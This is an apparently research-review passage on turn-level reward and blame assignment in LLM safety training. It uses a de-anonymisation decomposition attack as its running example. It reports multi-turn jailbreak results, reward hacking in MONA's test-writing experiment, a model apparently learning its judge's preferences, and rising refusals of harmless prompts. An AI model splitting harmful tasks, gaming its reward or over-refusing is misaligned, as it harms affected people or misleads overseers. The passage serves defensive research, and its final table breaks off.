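A trainer could instead simulate an asker who pools the answers from three conversations, and score all three as one episode. That would restore the penalty, but the model could learn little from it. In the third conversation it sees only a question about an occupation, so training can only make it more or less willing to answer everyone who asks. If one asker in 1,000 is collecting the pieces, refusing stops that person but also turns away the other 999. To treat that person differently from the others, the model would need a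 record linking the conversations, like the one a stateful monitor keeps.

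## Rewarding each answer on its own

In standard chatbot training, a judge scores each answer separately, so a later mistake can't lower the score of a greeting. The trainer doesn't need a transcript or a record of who asked.

However, the judge has to score the answer without knowing what the asker will combine it with. This doesn't matter for a poem, and working instructions for a poison score zero anyway. Dual-use information is harder to score because the same text helps some people and endangers others. In an example from OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary of one of the company's training methods, someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display could be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives. A parent who wants to protect a child and a person who wants to harm one may both ask what tactics predators use. Often the same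 details make such an answer both useful and dangerous, so a judge can't simply reward the useful parts and penalise the rest.

### From the asker's intent to the answer

OpenAI used to train its models to infer from a request whether the user meant harm, and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this training and shows how it can fail. In its example, o3, a model trained this way, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious, although a bomb-maker could have used the information equally well in both cases.

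Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to judge the text the model writes. Training starts with example answers from a reasoning model, which consults the relevant safety policy and chooses among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Another model filters out unsafe examples.

Reinforcement learning follows. Two scoring models each give every answer a number from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

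reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or clear violation, and in between for a borderline case. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or offering good alternatives. Both scores depend on the prompt and the final answer. Yuan and colleagues do not say in their main text whether the prompt includes earlier turns.

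Suppose a detailed answer to a dual-use request scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general answer scores 0.5 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.18, 0.5 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer. If the trainer added the scores instead, the detailed answer and the bare refusal would tie at 1.1.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, so that the test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not highly actionable help with a theft. Intent still counts when a user states a harmful aim, and the model should then refuse even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

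Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3. Those two models differ in much more than safety training, so the researchers also trained two test models that differed only in that. The safe-completion version was again safer on dual-use prompts, and the two were about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

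| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, then, the reviewers noticed a large gain in helpfulness and at most a small one in safety.

The new method also made mistakes less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These ratings measure only the harm an answer could do by itself, so they don't reflect that a low-harm answer may still be a useful piece of something larger.

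### The same task with different intents

If a model handles dual-use requests well, its answer should change when the apparent intent changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 models. They built 115 sets of requests, each with benign, dual-use and malicious versions of one task, matched for topic, complexity and level of detail. They also reworded each dual-use request four times.

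An average safety score can hide inconsistent behaviour. A model scores 67% if it answers two of the three versions safely in every set, but also if it answers all three safely in two thirds of the sets and none safely in the rest. Uppaal and colleagues also counted the sets in which all three answers were safe, which gives 0% in the first case and 67% in the second. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 did better on this stricter count.

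The results for dual-use requests are awkward for any method that relies on keeping answers general.

| How the model answered | Share of answers | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that even an abstract answer can reveal mechanisms and weak points. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because the type of answer was left to the models. If they tended to give general answers when a request looked dangerous, that alone would raise the 58%.

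Rewording a dual-use request changed whether a model answered safely in 25% of the sets, which is more often than it should have. In 53%, the model answered every wording safely, and in 21% it answered every wording unsafely. Models had more difficulty with requests for explanations and troubleshooting than with requests for a plan, perhaps because the risks are less obvious. Privacy was one of the two weakest subject areas.

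GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, scored highest for safe and useful answers to dual-use requests, with 0.63 out of 1 compared with an average of 0.48. When the researchers showed it requests that it had answered unsafely, it often correctly classified them as needing a limited answer or a refusal. It had apparently learned the rule but didn't always apply it. The benchmark had no refusal-trained version of GPT-5.4, so we can't tell from the score how much safe-completion training contributed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own.

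OpenAI has since started to use more context for some risks. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training that extends safe-completion to account for warning signs from earlier in a conversation. A separate model writes short, temporary notes about serious warning signs, and ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses increased by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others, but the company does not give the starting rates.

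The work covers only those two kinds of risk so far, although OpenAI may extend it to biology and cybersecurity. It looks for signs of distress or harmful intent that change the meaning of a later request. Someone who asks for the anonymous reviewer's district, birth year and occupation may show neither.

### One answer for everyone who asks

A model usually can't check why a person wants something, but it can consider who tends to ask. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message. If the message asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most senders are probably curious or worried about safety, so Claude should tell them what not to combine and why. If the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas,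 Claude should be more hesitant.

Askell and colleagues conclude that Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". The best policy depends on the stakes as well as the number of bad actors. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could do harm with them. It can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking want to do harm, because they could do little damage or because the other users would benefit greatly. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses their document in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

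In the constitution, Askell and colleagues write that thinking about policies can also help against decomposition attacks, in which users try to split a harmful task into parts that seem innocuous. They don't explain how, and the reviewer's case shows that applying the idea to these attacks isn't simple.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for each of the three facts about the reviewer. For each fact, 999 of them are honest and gain benefit B from the answer. The other is the same person each time, who collects all three facts and will do harm H by exposing the reviewer.

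| Policy | Benefit to honest askers | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Give all three facts | 2,997B | H |
| Always withhold the same fact | 1,998B | 0 |
| Withhold all three | 0 | 0 |

Giving out all three facts is best if H is less than 999B. If H is greater, the best policy is to withhold one fact from everybody and give out the other two.

A model that considers each question separately will have trouble finding that policy. If it counts the whole of H against each answer, it withholds all three facts as soon as H exceeds 999B, and honest askers lose two facts that would have been safe to give. If it counts a third of H against each answer, it gives out all three facts until H exceeds 2,997B, which is too lenient when H is between 999B and 2,997B. No equal share of the blame leads to the best policy, because the facts are interchangeable, so equal shares treat them all alike, while the best policy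 withholds only one.

A trainer who knew about the combination could choose one fact, such as the birth year, and teach the model never to reveal it. This would work even if the questions came from separate accounts, and nobody would have to record who asked what. But the trainer would have to identify the dangerous combination in advance and choose the right fact to withhold. In the variant with the employer, withholding only the occupation would achieve nothing, and withholding the birth year wouldn't stop anyone who had already found it in a newspaper.

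Within one conversation, the imagined crowd of senders can change with each question. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the district, and one of them is collecting all three facts. Each of the others has a one in ten chance of also asking for the birth year and, independently, a one in ten chance of asking for the occupation. About ten honest people and the collector will then ask for all three, so the collector's share of the senders rises from 0.1% to about 9%. Whether 9% justifies a refusal depends on H. If the collector uses a separate account for each question, the share stays at 0.1%.

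### What training on single answers can guarantee

Single-answer training might still protect whole conversations if the model applies what it has learned to new situations. Li and colleagues trained models on 400 single requests and worked out when this would happen. Their method, TRACE (Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure), assigns credit among the words of one answer rather than among the answers of a conversation.

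Each training request comes with a safe answer to encourage and a rejected one to discourage. To weight the words of the safe answer, the researchers compare the original model with a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse. A word scores highly if the original is much likelier than the copy to write it. Each word also receives part of the credit for what follows:

G_j = r_j + λ × G_{j+1}

Here r_j is the score of word j, and its total G_j is r_j plus a fraction λ of the next word's total. Suppose the words of "I cannot help" score 1.2, 2 and 0. With λ = 0.5, "cannot" has a total of 2 and "I" has 1.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2, so "I", which opens the refusal, gets the most weight. With no credit passed back (λ = 0), multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 43.6% of the time. The rate fell to 27.1% with λ = 0.5 but rose to 40.3% with λ = 0.9. In the rejected answer, TRACE targets both selected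 words and likely substitutes for them.

Li and colleagues define the risk of a conversation with T turns as the expected number of unsafe answers:

risk = Pr(answer 1 is unsafe) + … + Pr(answer T is unsafe)

They first prove that a training loss on single answers puts no useful limit on this risk by itself. The loss depends only on how the model responds to a finite set of training requests. Consider a conversation that opens with a message longer than any of those requests. Every later turn has that message in its history, so no point in the conversation matches the training data. Two models can therefore have the same loss even if one gives only safe answers in this conversation, for a risk of 0, and the other gives only unsafe ones, for a risk of T.

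Small risks also add up over a conversation. If a model that hasn't yet given an unsafe answer has at least a 5% chance of giving one on each turn, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten turns is at least 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The argument about the loss applies to any training on a finite set of contexts, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and that includes their own method. Training on whole conversations would have the same gap for conversations unlike the ones in the data. To get a limit, one has to assume that lessons from the training requests carry over:

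risk ≤ [1 − ρ × (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

The terms have the following meanings:

- B is a starting budget. It adds up the original model's chance of writing an unsafe word at each point that a conversation with the trained model reaches.
- ρ is the share of B at points that the training covers. A point counts as covered if it matches a training request with the same harmful aim, and training made unsafe words less likely there.
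- Δ measures how strongly training suppressed unsafe words on the matching requests.
- ε allows for differences between a training request and the matching point in a conversation.
- L is any increase in unsafe words at points that the training doesn't cover.

If ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3, ε = 0.5 and L = 0, the limit is about 31% of B, since e^(1 − 3) is about 0.135. The limit falls below B only if Δ is greater than 2ε. If ε were 1.5, the exponent would be 0 and the limit would equal B, so the training would guarantee no improvement. Even perfect suppression leaves the uncovered share, which is 20% of B here. The proof also requires every unsafe answer to contain an unsafe word at one of the points that B counts.

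Li and colleagues did not measure ρ, ε or L. B can also exceed the number of turns, so even a large reduction may leave the limit too high to rule anything out. The theorem therefore explains how single-answer training could make conversations safer, but it does not guarantee that any of the models they trained is safe.

Li and colleagues report that mean attack success fell from 52.81% to 28.98% across five models and seven kinds of multi-turn attack. The first figure matches the average for W-DOOR, an earlier training method, rather than the untrained models' average of about 57%. For the two largest models, the researchers used a simplified version of W-DOOR, which makes the comparison less demanding.

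Some of the comparison figures also look like copying errors. W-DOOR's results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.6-27B are identical to two decimal places on six of the seven attacks. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B and untrained Qwen-3.5-27B have identical results on all seven. Without the two models that share W-DOOR results, W-DOOR averages 48.6% and TRACE averages 27.8%, so the improvement doesn't depend on those entries.

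All seven tests count an attack as successful if at least one answer is harmful, and the risk formula also counts only answers that are unsafe individually. It gives the reviewer's conversation a risk of 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. A model could therefore have the lowest risk by this measure and still reveal the reviewer's name to anyone who asks three questions.

The definition allows a judge to call the third answer unsafe because of the first two, but the theorem would still offer little protection. Training a model to refuse direct requests for the name won't necessarily make it less likely to state an occupation. If it remains as likely to state the occupation as before, that point can count as covered only if Δ is at most 2ε, and then the limit is at least B.

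### Cheap, fair and blind to combinations

Scoring each answer on its own has several advantages. The judge reads only one request and one answer, so the trainer doesn't have to simulate long conversations or average over many of them before harmless answers stop being blamed. An answer about the reviewer's favourite restaurant gets the score it deserves the first time. Earlier questions don't affect how a new one is treated, so a stranger who asks for the district gets it whatever other people have asked, and nobody has to store past requests. The scheme should also be predictable, although the results for reworded requests show that current models fall well short of that.

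Rewarding each answer on its own encourages the harm as well as failing to penalize it. Suppose the judge gives each of the three answers about the reviewer full marks for helpfulness and safety. Each answer then gets a reward of 1, so the conversation that exposes the reviewer gets 3, the highest possible total. If the model had described the occupation vaguely, as work in transport, helpfulness might have dropped to 0.6 and the total to 2.6. When a collector spreads the questions over separate accounts, rewarding whole conversations teaches the model nothing about the harm, while rewarding each answer trains it to supply the pieces in full.

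A trainer could lower the safety score of every detail that might help identify somebody. That would bring back the rule that every piece is at fault, which makes answers less useful to people with honest reasons for asking. Glukhov and colleagues proved a limit on usefulness that makes part of this loss unavoidable.

The biology test by Brown and colleagues gives some evidence of how much a cautious model can give away in pieces. Its strong model was GPT-5, trained with safe-completions. GPT-5 refused most of the hazardous questions when asked directly, but its answers to harmless-looking questions raised a weak model's score on the hazardous ones. The test had no refusal-trained GPT-5 for comparison, so it doesn't show whether safe-completion made the problem better or worse.

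Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tell Claude that it isn't the last line of defence against misuse and can rely on Anthropic and the businesses that deploy it to have their own safeguards. This is sensible when an attack leaves suspicious traces for a monitor to collect, but three ordinary questions about a reviewer would probably not trigger the monitor either.

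## Rewarding each turn in the light of the conversation

A judge who reads only the occupation answer has no reason to object to it. A judge who reads the whole transcript can see that the asker already has the reviewer's district and birth year, and can give the first two answers full marks and the third a zero. Under this scoring, a stranger who asks only for the occupation still gets it.

This costs more than scoring answers singly, and it works only if the judge can tell what the answers reveal together.

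### What the judge reads and scores

In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models that accept images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Their data included 11,270 conversations, averaging about four turns, in which a simulated attacker worked towards a harmful goal. Their method, TAD-Align, first uses about 500 single requests to teach a model to explain its refusals. It then applies reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per conversation. A larger model, InternVL3-78B, reads the dialogue and scores each answer from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and from −3 to 3 for safety.

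Under the scoring instructions, an answer scores −2 if its wording is harmless but it conveys something harmful within the full conversation, which a judge of single answers would miss. In principle, this rule could penalize the occupation answer. But the judge would have to notice that only one club member fits all three facts, and the conversation doesn't include the asker's membership list, which shows this.

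The attacker's questions were meant to add up to a harmful request, so these conversations come closer to combined harm than most training data. But the published results don't separate answers that were harmful only in context from openly harmful ones. Some of the data may not involve harm. One example, filed under sensitive information, ends with a question about protecting government systems from breaches, and the answer recommends encryption and regular audits.

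On a test with eight-turn conversations, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 48.9% to 28.1% after training. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 17.0% to 12.8% on one test, so using a judge that looks for hidden harm doesn't necessarily make a model refuse more. Reinforcement learning without the refusal training brought only modest gains, so the turn scores don't explain all of the improvement.

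The judge scores each turn, but TAD-Align combines the scores into one number per conversation and applies the resulting advantage to every answer, as an outcome-level reward would. A trainer could instead base each answer's advantage on that answer's score, which would penalise only the answer about the occupation.

### Adding up the turns

If the trainer adds up the scores to get one number per conversation, good turns can offset a bad one. On a scale from −3 to 3, five answers at 3 and one at −3 add up to 12, while three answers at 3 add up to only 9, although nothing went wrong in that conversation. Averaging the scores removes the reward for length, but a bad answer still matters less the more good ones surround it.

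Taking the minimum prevents this. *Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) proposed it for mathematical reasoning, in a method called PURE. Cheng and colleagues found that when training added up the scores of reasoning steps, models learned to produce steps that scored well without solving the problem. PURE instead values each step by the lowest score from that step onwards. If four steps score 1, 1, 0 and 1, their values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the last step is not penalized for the earlier mistake.

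The drawback is that a minimum ignores everything except the worst score. A conversation with one bad answer does as badly as one with ten, and a model that corrects nine of the ten gets no reward for it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, therefore mixed the two:

reward = λ × (worst turn) + (1 − λ) × (average turn)

With λ = 0.5, nine answers at 1 and one at 0 give 0.45, while ten at 0 give 0.

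Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of weighting turns when training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original.

| Weighting | Attacks that succeeded | Preferred for safety | Preferred for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All turns equal | 29.5% | 54% | 27% |
| Lowest safety score | 10.4% | 53% | 52% |
| TAD-Align | 28.1% | 58% | 63% |

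They favour their own weighting as the better balance. A developer worried mainly about a single dangerous answer would probably choose the minimum, which cut successful attacks by far the most. The comparison may not be very stable, though. In another test, giving helpfulness ten times more weight in the reward oddly lowered the preference for helpfulness from 63% to 27%.

TAD-Align gives more weight to turns on which the model behaves inconsistently. For each turn, it takes the variance and the mean of the safety scores across the eight attempts and calculates

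U = variance × e^(−mean)

Each turn's weight is e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all turns. Suppose that on one turn of three, half the attempts score 2 and half score 0, while every attempt scores 2 on the other two. The inconsistent turn has U = 0.37 and gets 42% of the weight, and each of the others gets 29%.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the exponential term also handles turns where the model is consistently unsafe. The formula doesn't support this. If all eight attempts score −3, the variance is zero, so U is zero and the turn gets the lowest possible weight.

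None of these formulas helps when every turn scores well. If the judge gives full marks to the answers about district, birth year and occupation in every attempt, the sum, average and minimum are all at their highest, and the variance is zero. A formula for combining scores can prevent a good answer's score from offsetting a bad one's, but it can't correct for harm that the judge missed.

### Training against an attacker who adapts

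Hu and colleagues also worked with models that accept images. They first trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 12,934 example dialogues. Then, during reinforcement learning, a tutor model scored each answer for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, given the conversation so far. The tutor also wrote the user's next message in reaction to the answer, so the attacks adapted to the model's current weaknesses. As in TAD-Align, each conversation received a single advantage, which applied to every answer in it.

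| Share of test conversations | 3B, before → after | 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unsafe answer | 82.1% → 32.2% | 67.9% → 28.2% |
| Unsafe final answer | 55.7% → 2.6% | 44.3% → 3.4% |
| Passed the main safety test | 12.6% → 55.6% | 24.7% → 64.9% |

After training, nearly all the remaining failures came before the final turn. A judge who looked only at the last answer would have found a problem in 2.6% of the smaller model's conversations, although 32.2% contained one.

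To count as a pass in the last row, a conversation needed an average safety score of at least 2.8 out of 3. Under the scoring instructions, a bare refusal scored 0 and a refusal with a lecture scored 2, so a model could fail without doing any harm. Part of the improvement in pass rates therefore comes from more tactful refusals. The first row is more informative, and it also shows a large gain.

The mixed reward accounts for a small part of that gain. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter model passed the main test 51.1% of the time instead of 55.5%. The example dialogues alone had brought it to 41.6%, and reinforcement learning without them reached only 24.5%. On an independent test, training cut the rate of successful attacks from 25.6% to 6.2% in two-turn conversations, but only from 33.5% to 20.8% in eight-turn ones.

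Most of the harm here seems to lie in particular answers, which are easier to recognise as harmful with the conversation history. In one worked case, a user spreads a question about breaking into a database over four turns. The untrained model already listed attack methods in its second answer, and a judge could have given that answer a low score without seeing the later turns. The trained model described the image in the first turn and withheld the harmful details in the other three.

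### A decision before the last answer

*ShallowDefend* rewards only the final turn and concentrates that reward on a single decision. Before each reply, the model writes one line about what the user is trying to do and a second committing to comply or refuse.

The researchers tried two rewards. The first is a rule that gives the model a score of 1 if its last decision matches the conversation's label and a reply follows. Each training conversation grew from a request already known to be harmful or harmless, which supplies the label. The second reward uses a judge model that reads the conversation and the last reply. The judge can accept a safe redirection as well as a refusal, and it requires real help when the conversation is harmless.

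| Model | Safe replies, five attack tests | Safe replies, attacks written by people | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Harmless prompts refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Trained with the rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Trained with the judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
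| Trained with the rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Trained with the judge | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The gain in safety is large for a signal that is so easy to produce. The researchers call the loss of helpfulness modest, but that is hard to accept because Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless prompts more than tripled under the rule.

Much of the model's safety comes from writing down its decision before it replies. When the researchers forced untrained models to write "refuse", every reply that followed was safe. A model trained without the decision line resisted human-written attacks less well than the untrained model did.

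They also tried distributing the final reward over all the turns. The model became less safe and refused less, apparently because the signal pushed it towards complying with everything. The early answers received a share of the final reward and were not scored individually, so this result isn't evidence against scoring each turn on its merits.

The harm in these conversations lies in one late answer. The rule could in principle also penalise combined harm, because it doesn't depend on the answer's content. If a training conversation started from the aim of exposing the reviewer, it would be labelled "harmful", and the right decision at the third question would be to refuse, even though an occupation is innocuous by itself.

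But suppose the training data also included conversations in which people with harmless aims asked the same three questions. Identical text would then have opposite labels. With equal numbers of each, always refusing and always complying would both earn half the available reward, so training would not favor either.

### Progress towards the final result

A trainer can also score a turn by how much it changes the expected result. *TRACE: Turn-level Reward Assignment via Credit Estimation* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that search the web. (The safety method by Li and colleagues, which trains on single requests, is a different method with the same acronym.) The trainer knows the correct answer to each search question. After every search or page the agent opens, a frozen copy of the original model calculates how probable that answer is, given everything found so far.

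Let d be the negative of the answer's average log-probability per token, plus a small constant. It is large when the answer looks unlikely and close to zero when the answer is nearly certain. The credit for a step is

credit = log(d before / d after)

A step that halves d earns log 2, or about 0.69, wherever it comes in the search, and a step that doesn't bring the answer closer earns nothing. The total credit depends only on where the search began and ended, so an agent can't raise it by adding pointless steps.

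Some searches help only when the agent opens one of the results, so the method also passes credit back to earlier steps. Each step receives a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two steps, with later steps counting less. The trainer then adds a fifth of this turn credit to the usual outcome-level advantage.

On a test called BrowseComp-Plus, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 7.2% of questions correctly before training, 30.0% after ordinary GRPO and 35.6% with turn credit. For a 30-billion-parameter model the figures were 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. These come from single runs, but turn credit also beat GRPO on the three other tests with both models.

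Nobody appears to have used this method to assign blame, but it is easy to reverse. The reversed method treats the reviewer's name as the "correct answer" and penalises whatever makes it more probable. Suppose the asker learns the district and birth year, asks about the reviewer's favourite restaurant, and then learns the occupation. The table below shows the resulting blame, using natural logarithms and setting the constant to 0.1, as in the experiments. The last column leaves out the share of the final outcome that the method adds to the last few steps.

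| Answer | Rise in log-probability | Blame from the log ratio | Blame after passing some back |
|---|---|---|---|
| District | 2.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Birth year | 2.30 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Favourite restaurant | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Occupation | 2.30 | 3.18 | 3.18 |

The plain rise in log-probability divides the blame equally among the three facts. The log ratio puts 75% of it on the occupation, although it did better than the plain rise in the search experiments, at 35.5% against 32.4%. Passing blame back to earlier answers makes the division worse. The restaurant answer, which revealed nothing, gets more blame than the birth year because it came just before the occupation.

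A design that teaches an agent to search well can therefore divide blame poorly. It also requires a short, known result, such as a name, so it doesn't suit a conversation that teaches a dangerous skill. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of a reference answer is a reliable guide when the right output is long or open-ended.

### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

These methods judge an answer by the conversation so far or by results the trainer has already seen. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead ask an overseer to judge where a step is likely to lead. They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes an apparently harmless early step to make an undeserved reward possible later.

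In one of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it when the program passed the model's own tests, and the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. This happens because the credit for an early step includes the rewards that come later. Leaving out any discounting,

ordinary return at step t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

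MONA return at step t = r_t + approval_t

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be in future. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because training optimizes one step at a time while the overseer considers later steps too. In the example, the overseer approves tests for being good tests, and passing them later adds nothing to the score for writing them. Writing an easy test therefore brings no advantage, even if the overseer would never have spotted the trick.

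The overseer has to give approval before seeing the results, or the later reward would affect the score. The method also prevents a model from learning a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its early steps.

In the reviewer's case, the asker has the plan. The model answers ordinary questions and gains nothing from the identification, so removing its incentive to scheme over several steps would not prevent the harm. MONA would catch the combined harm only if the overseer foresaw the combination and lowered the approval accordingly.

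That forecast is difficult even for an overseer who knows the danger. In the earlier example, a crowd of 1,000 shrinks about tenfold with each further question and includes one collector who will do harm H. An overseer who expects the model to answer everything should assign 0.1% of H to the answer about the district, about 1% to the one about the birth year and about 9% to the one about the occupation.

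An overseer who expects the model to refuse the third question should not penalize the first two answers, since they would no longer lead to the harm. The right approval for the answer about the district therefore depends on how the model will behave two questions later, and training keeps changing that behaviour.

### Misjudged context, suspicion and gaming

Judges can disagree considerably about whole conversations. *ShallowDefend* compares several judges on the same tests. On one set of conversations, StrongREJECT rated 42.4% of the untrained Llama model's replies safe, while Llama Guard 3 rated 97.4% safe. Training with one of these judges would teach a model something quite different from training with the other.

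Judges can also agree well with people. Hu and colleagues had three annotators check 200 dialogues, and their main judge matched the annotators' pass-or-fail decisions 89% of the time, close to the annotators' 91% agreement with each other. But that check didn't measure whether a judge can recognise harm in a set of answers that each look fine.

A judge or model that looks for hidden aims may also see them where there are none. The refusal rates in *ShallowDefend* are a reason for concern, although XSTest consists of single prompts, which can't show how much suspicion builds up over a conversation. The harmless training conversations had the same length and general form as the attacks but came from an ordinary chat dataset. A harder test would include innocent people who ask the same questions as attackers, such as a historian of the club who wants the reviewer's district, birth year and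 occupation.

Models can also learn to score well without becoming safer. With the rule-based reward, a model could have earned credit by writing "refuse" with no reply after it, so the researchers made the reward depend on an actual reply. Scoring instructions that give gracious refusals higher marks have a milder form of the same weakness, because a model can raise its safety score by explaining its refusals better without protecting anyone further.

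The judge-trained version of Qwen3-8B shows signs of this. On one set of attacks, HarmBench-13B, the judge that had supplied its training reward, rated 97.9% of its replies safe, while a different judge, Qwen3Guard, rated only 74.4% safe. For the version trained with the rule, the figures were 98.8% and 90.1%. Qwen3Guard is evidently stricter, but the drop was larger for the judge-trained version, as one would expect if that model had partly learned its own judge's preferences. With Llama the drop was under five points, so the effect is not consistent.

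### Blame on the last answer

Even a judge who notices the combination will usually object only when it is complete, and so will penalize the last answer. This works fairly well for preventing the identification within one conversation. The model also sees the history, so it can learn to refuse a third fact after giving two, while still giving that fact to someone who hasn't received the other two.

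This way of dividing blame is arbitrary because it depends on the order of the questions, like the completing-piece rule in secrecy law. There may also be no penalty if the asker got one of the facts from a newspaper or through another account.

A judge could spread the penalty over the answers that contributed, but would have to leave out the restaurant and decide how to treat an occupation and an employer that can replace each other. A plausible reading of the transcript is weak evidence for that division. Zhang treats judges' scores as proxies for causal credit unless someone has checked them by changing an answer, or continuing the conversation from that point, and observing the result.

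## Dividing blame by asking what would have happened otherwise

Under the but-for test, which is common in law, an act counts as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Applying the test to a conversation means removing one answer and checking whether the asker could still identify the reviewer. The result doesn't depend on how suspicious the answer looked to a judge.

The test works badly when several acts combine, and researchers in computer science and game theory have developed other measures. Three of them use the same ingredients as the but-for test. Let N be the set of all the answers the model gave. For any set S of answers, let v(S) be 1 if an asker with the membership list and only those answers could name the reviewer, and 0 otherwise. (A trainer could replace the 0 and 1 with a graded quantity such as leakage.)

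### Four ways to score an answer

The but-for score of answer i is

but-for(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

When the model has given the district, birth year and occupation, v(N) is 1. Removing any one of these answers leaves ten candidates, so each answer scores 1.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, show a weakness of this test with an election that someone wins 11–0. No single vote made a difference, so under the but-for test no vote caused the victory. They instead count how many other things would have to change before the vote became decisive. If k is the smallest such number, then

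degree of responsibility(i) = 1/(1 + k)

In the election, five other supporters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, so k is 5 and each vote for the winner gets 1/6. If the actual result was 6–5, k is 0 and each winning vote gets 1. An act that isn't a cause gets 0. For the three facts about the reviewer, k is 0, so each answer gets 1.

The Shapley value considers every order in which the answers could have arrived and averages what each answer adds when its turn comes:

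Shapley(i) = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S runs over every set of the other answers, |S| is the number of answers in it, and n is the total number of answers. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The three facts have six possible orders, and the occupation comes last in two of them, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The district and the birth year also have a Shapley value of 1/3 each.

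The Banzhaf index began as a measure of voting power. It ignores order and gives every set the same weight:

Banzhaf(i) = [1/2^(n − 1)] × sum over S of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

An answer's index is the share of sets of other answers that it would turn from safe to unsafe. The district and the birth year can form four such sets, containing neither, only the district, only the birth year, or both. Adding the occupation identifies the reviewer only when the set contains both, so the occupation's index is 1/4.

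In the variant, the model also names the employer, and the asker needs the district, the birth year and at least one of the other two facts. The Shapley weight is 2! × 1!/4! = 1/12 for a set of two other answers and 3! × 0!/4! = 1/4 for a set of three. The Banzhaf weight is always 1/8.

| Answer | Sets of other answers that it would complete | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| District | Birth year and occupation; birth year and employer; all three others | 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 5/12 | 3/8 |
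| Birth year | District and occupation; district and employer; all three others | 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 5/12 | 3/8 |
| Occupation | District and birth year | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| Employer | District and birth year | 1/12 | 1/8 |

The occupation scores 0 on the but-for test, because the asker could have used the employer instead. Its degree of responsibility is 1/2, because k is 1: the occupation would become decisive after one other change, withholding the employer. The employer gets the same scores.

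| | But-for | Responsibility | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three facts** | | | | |
| Each fact | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| **Employer added** | | | | |
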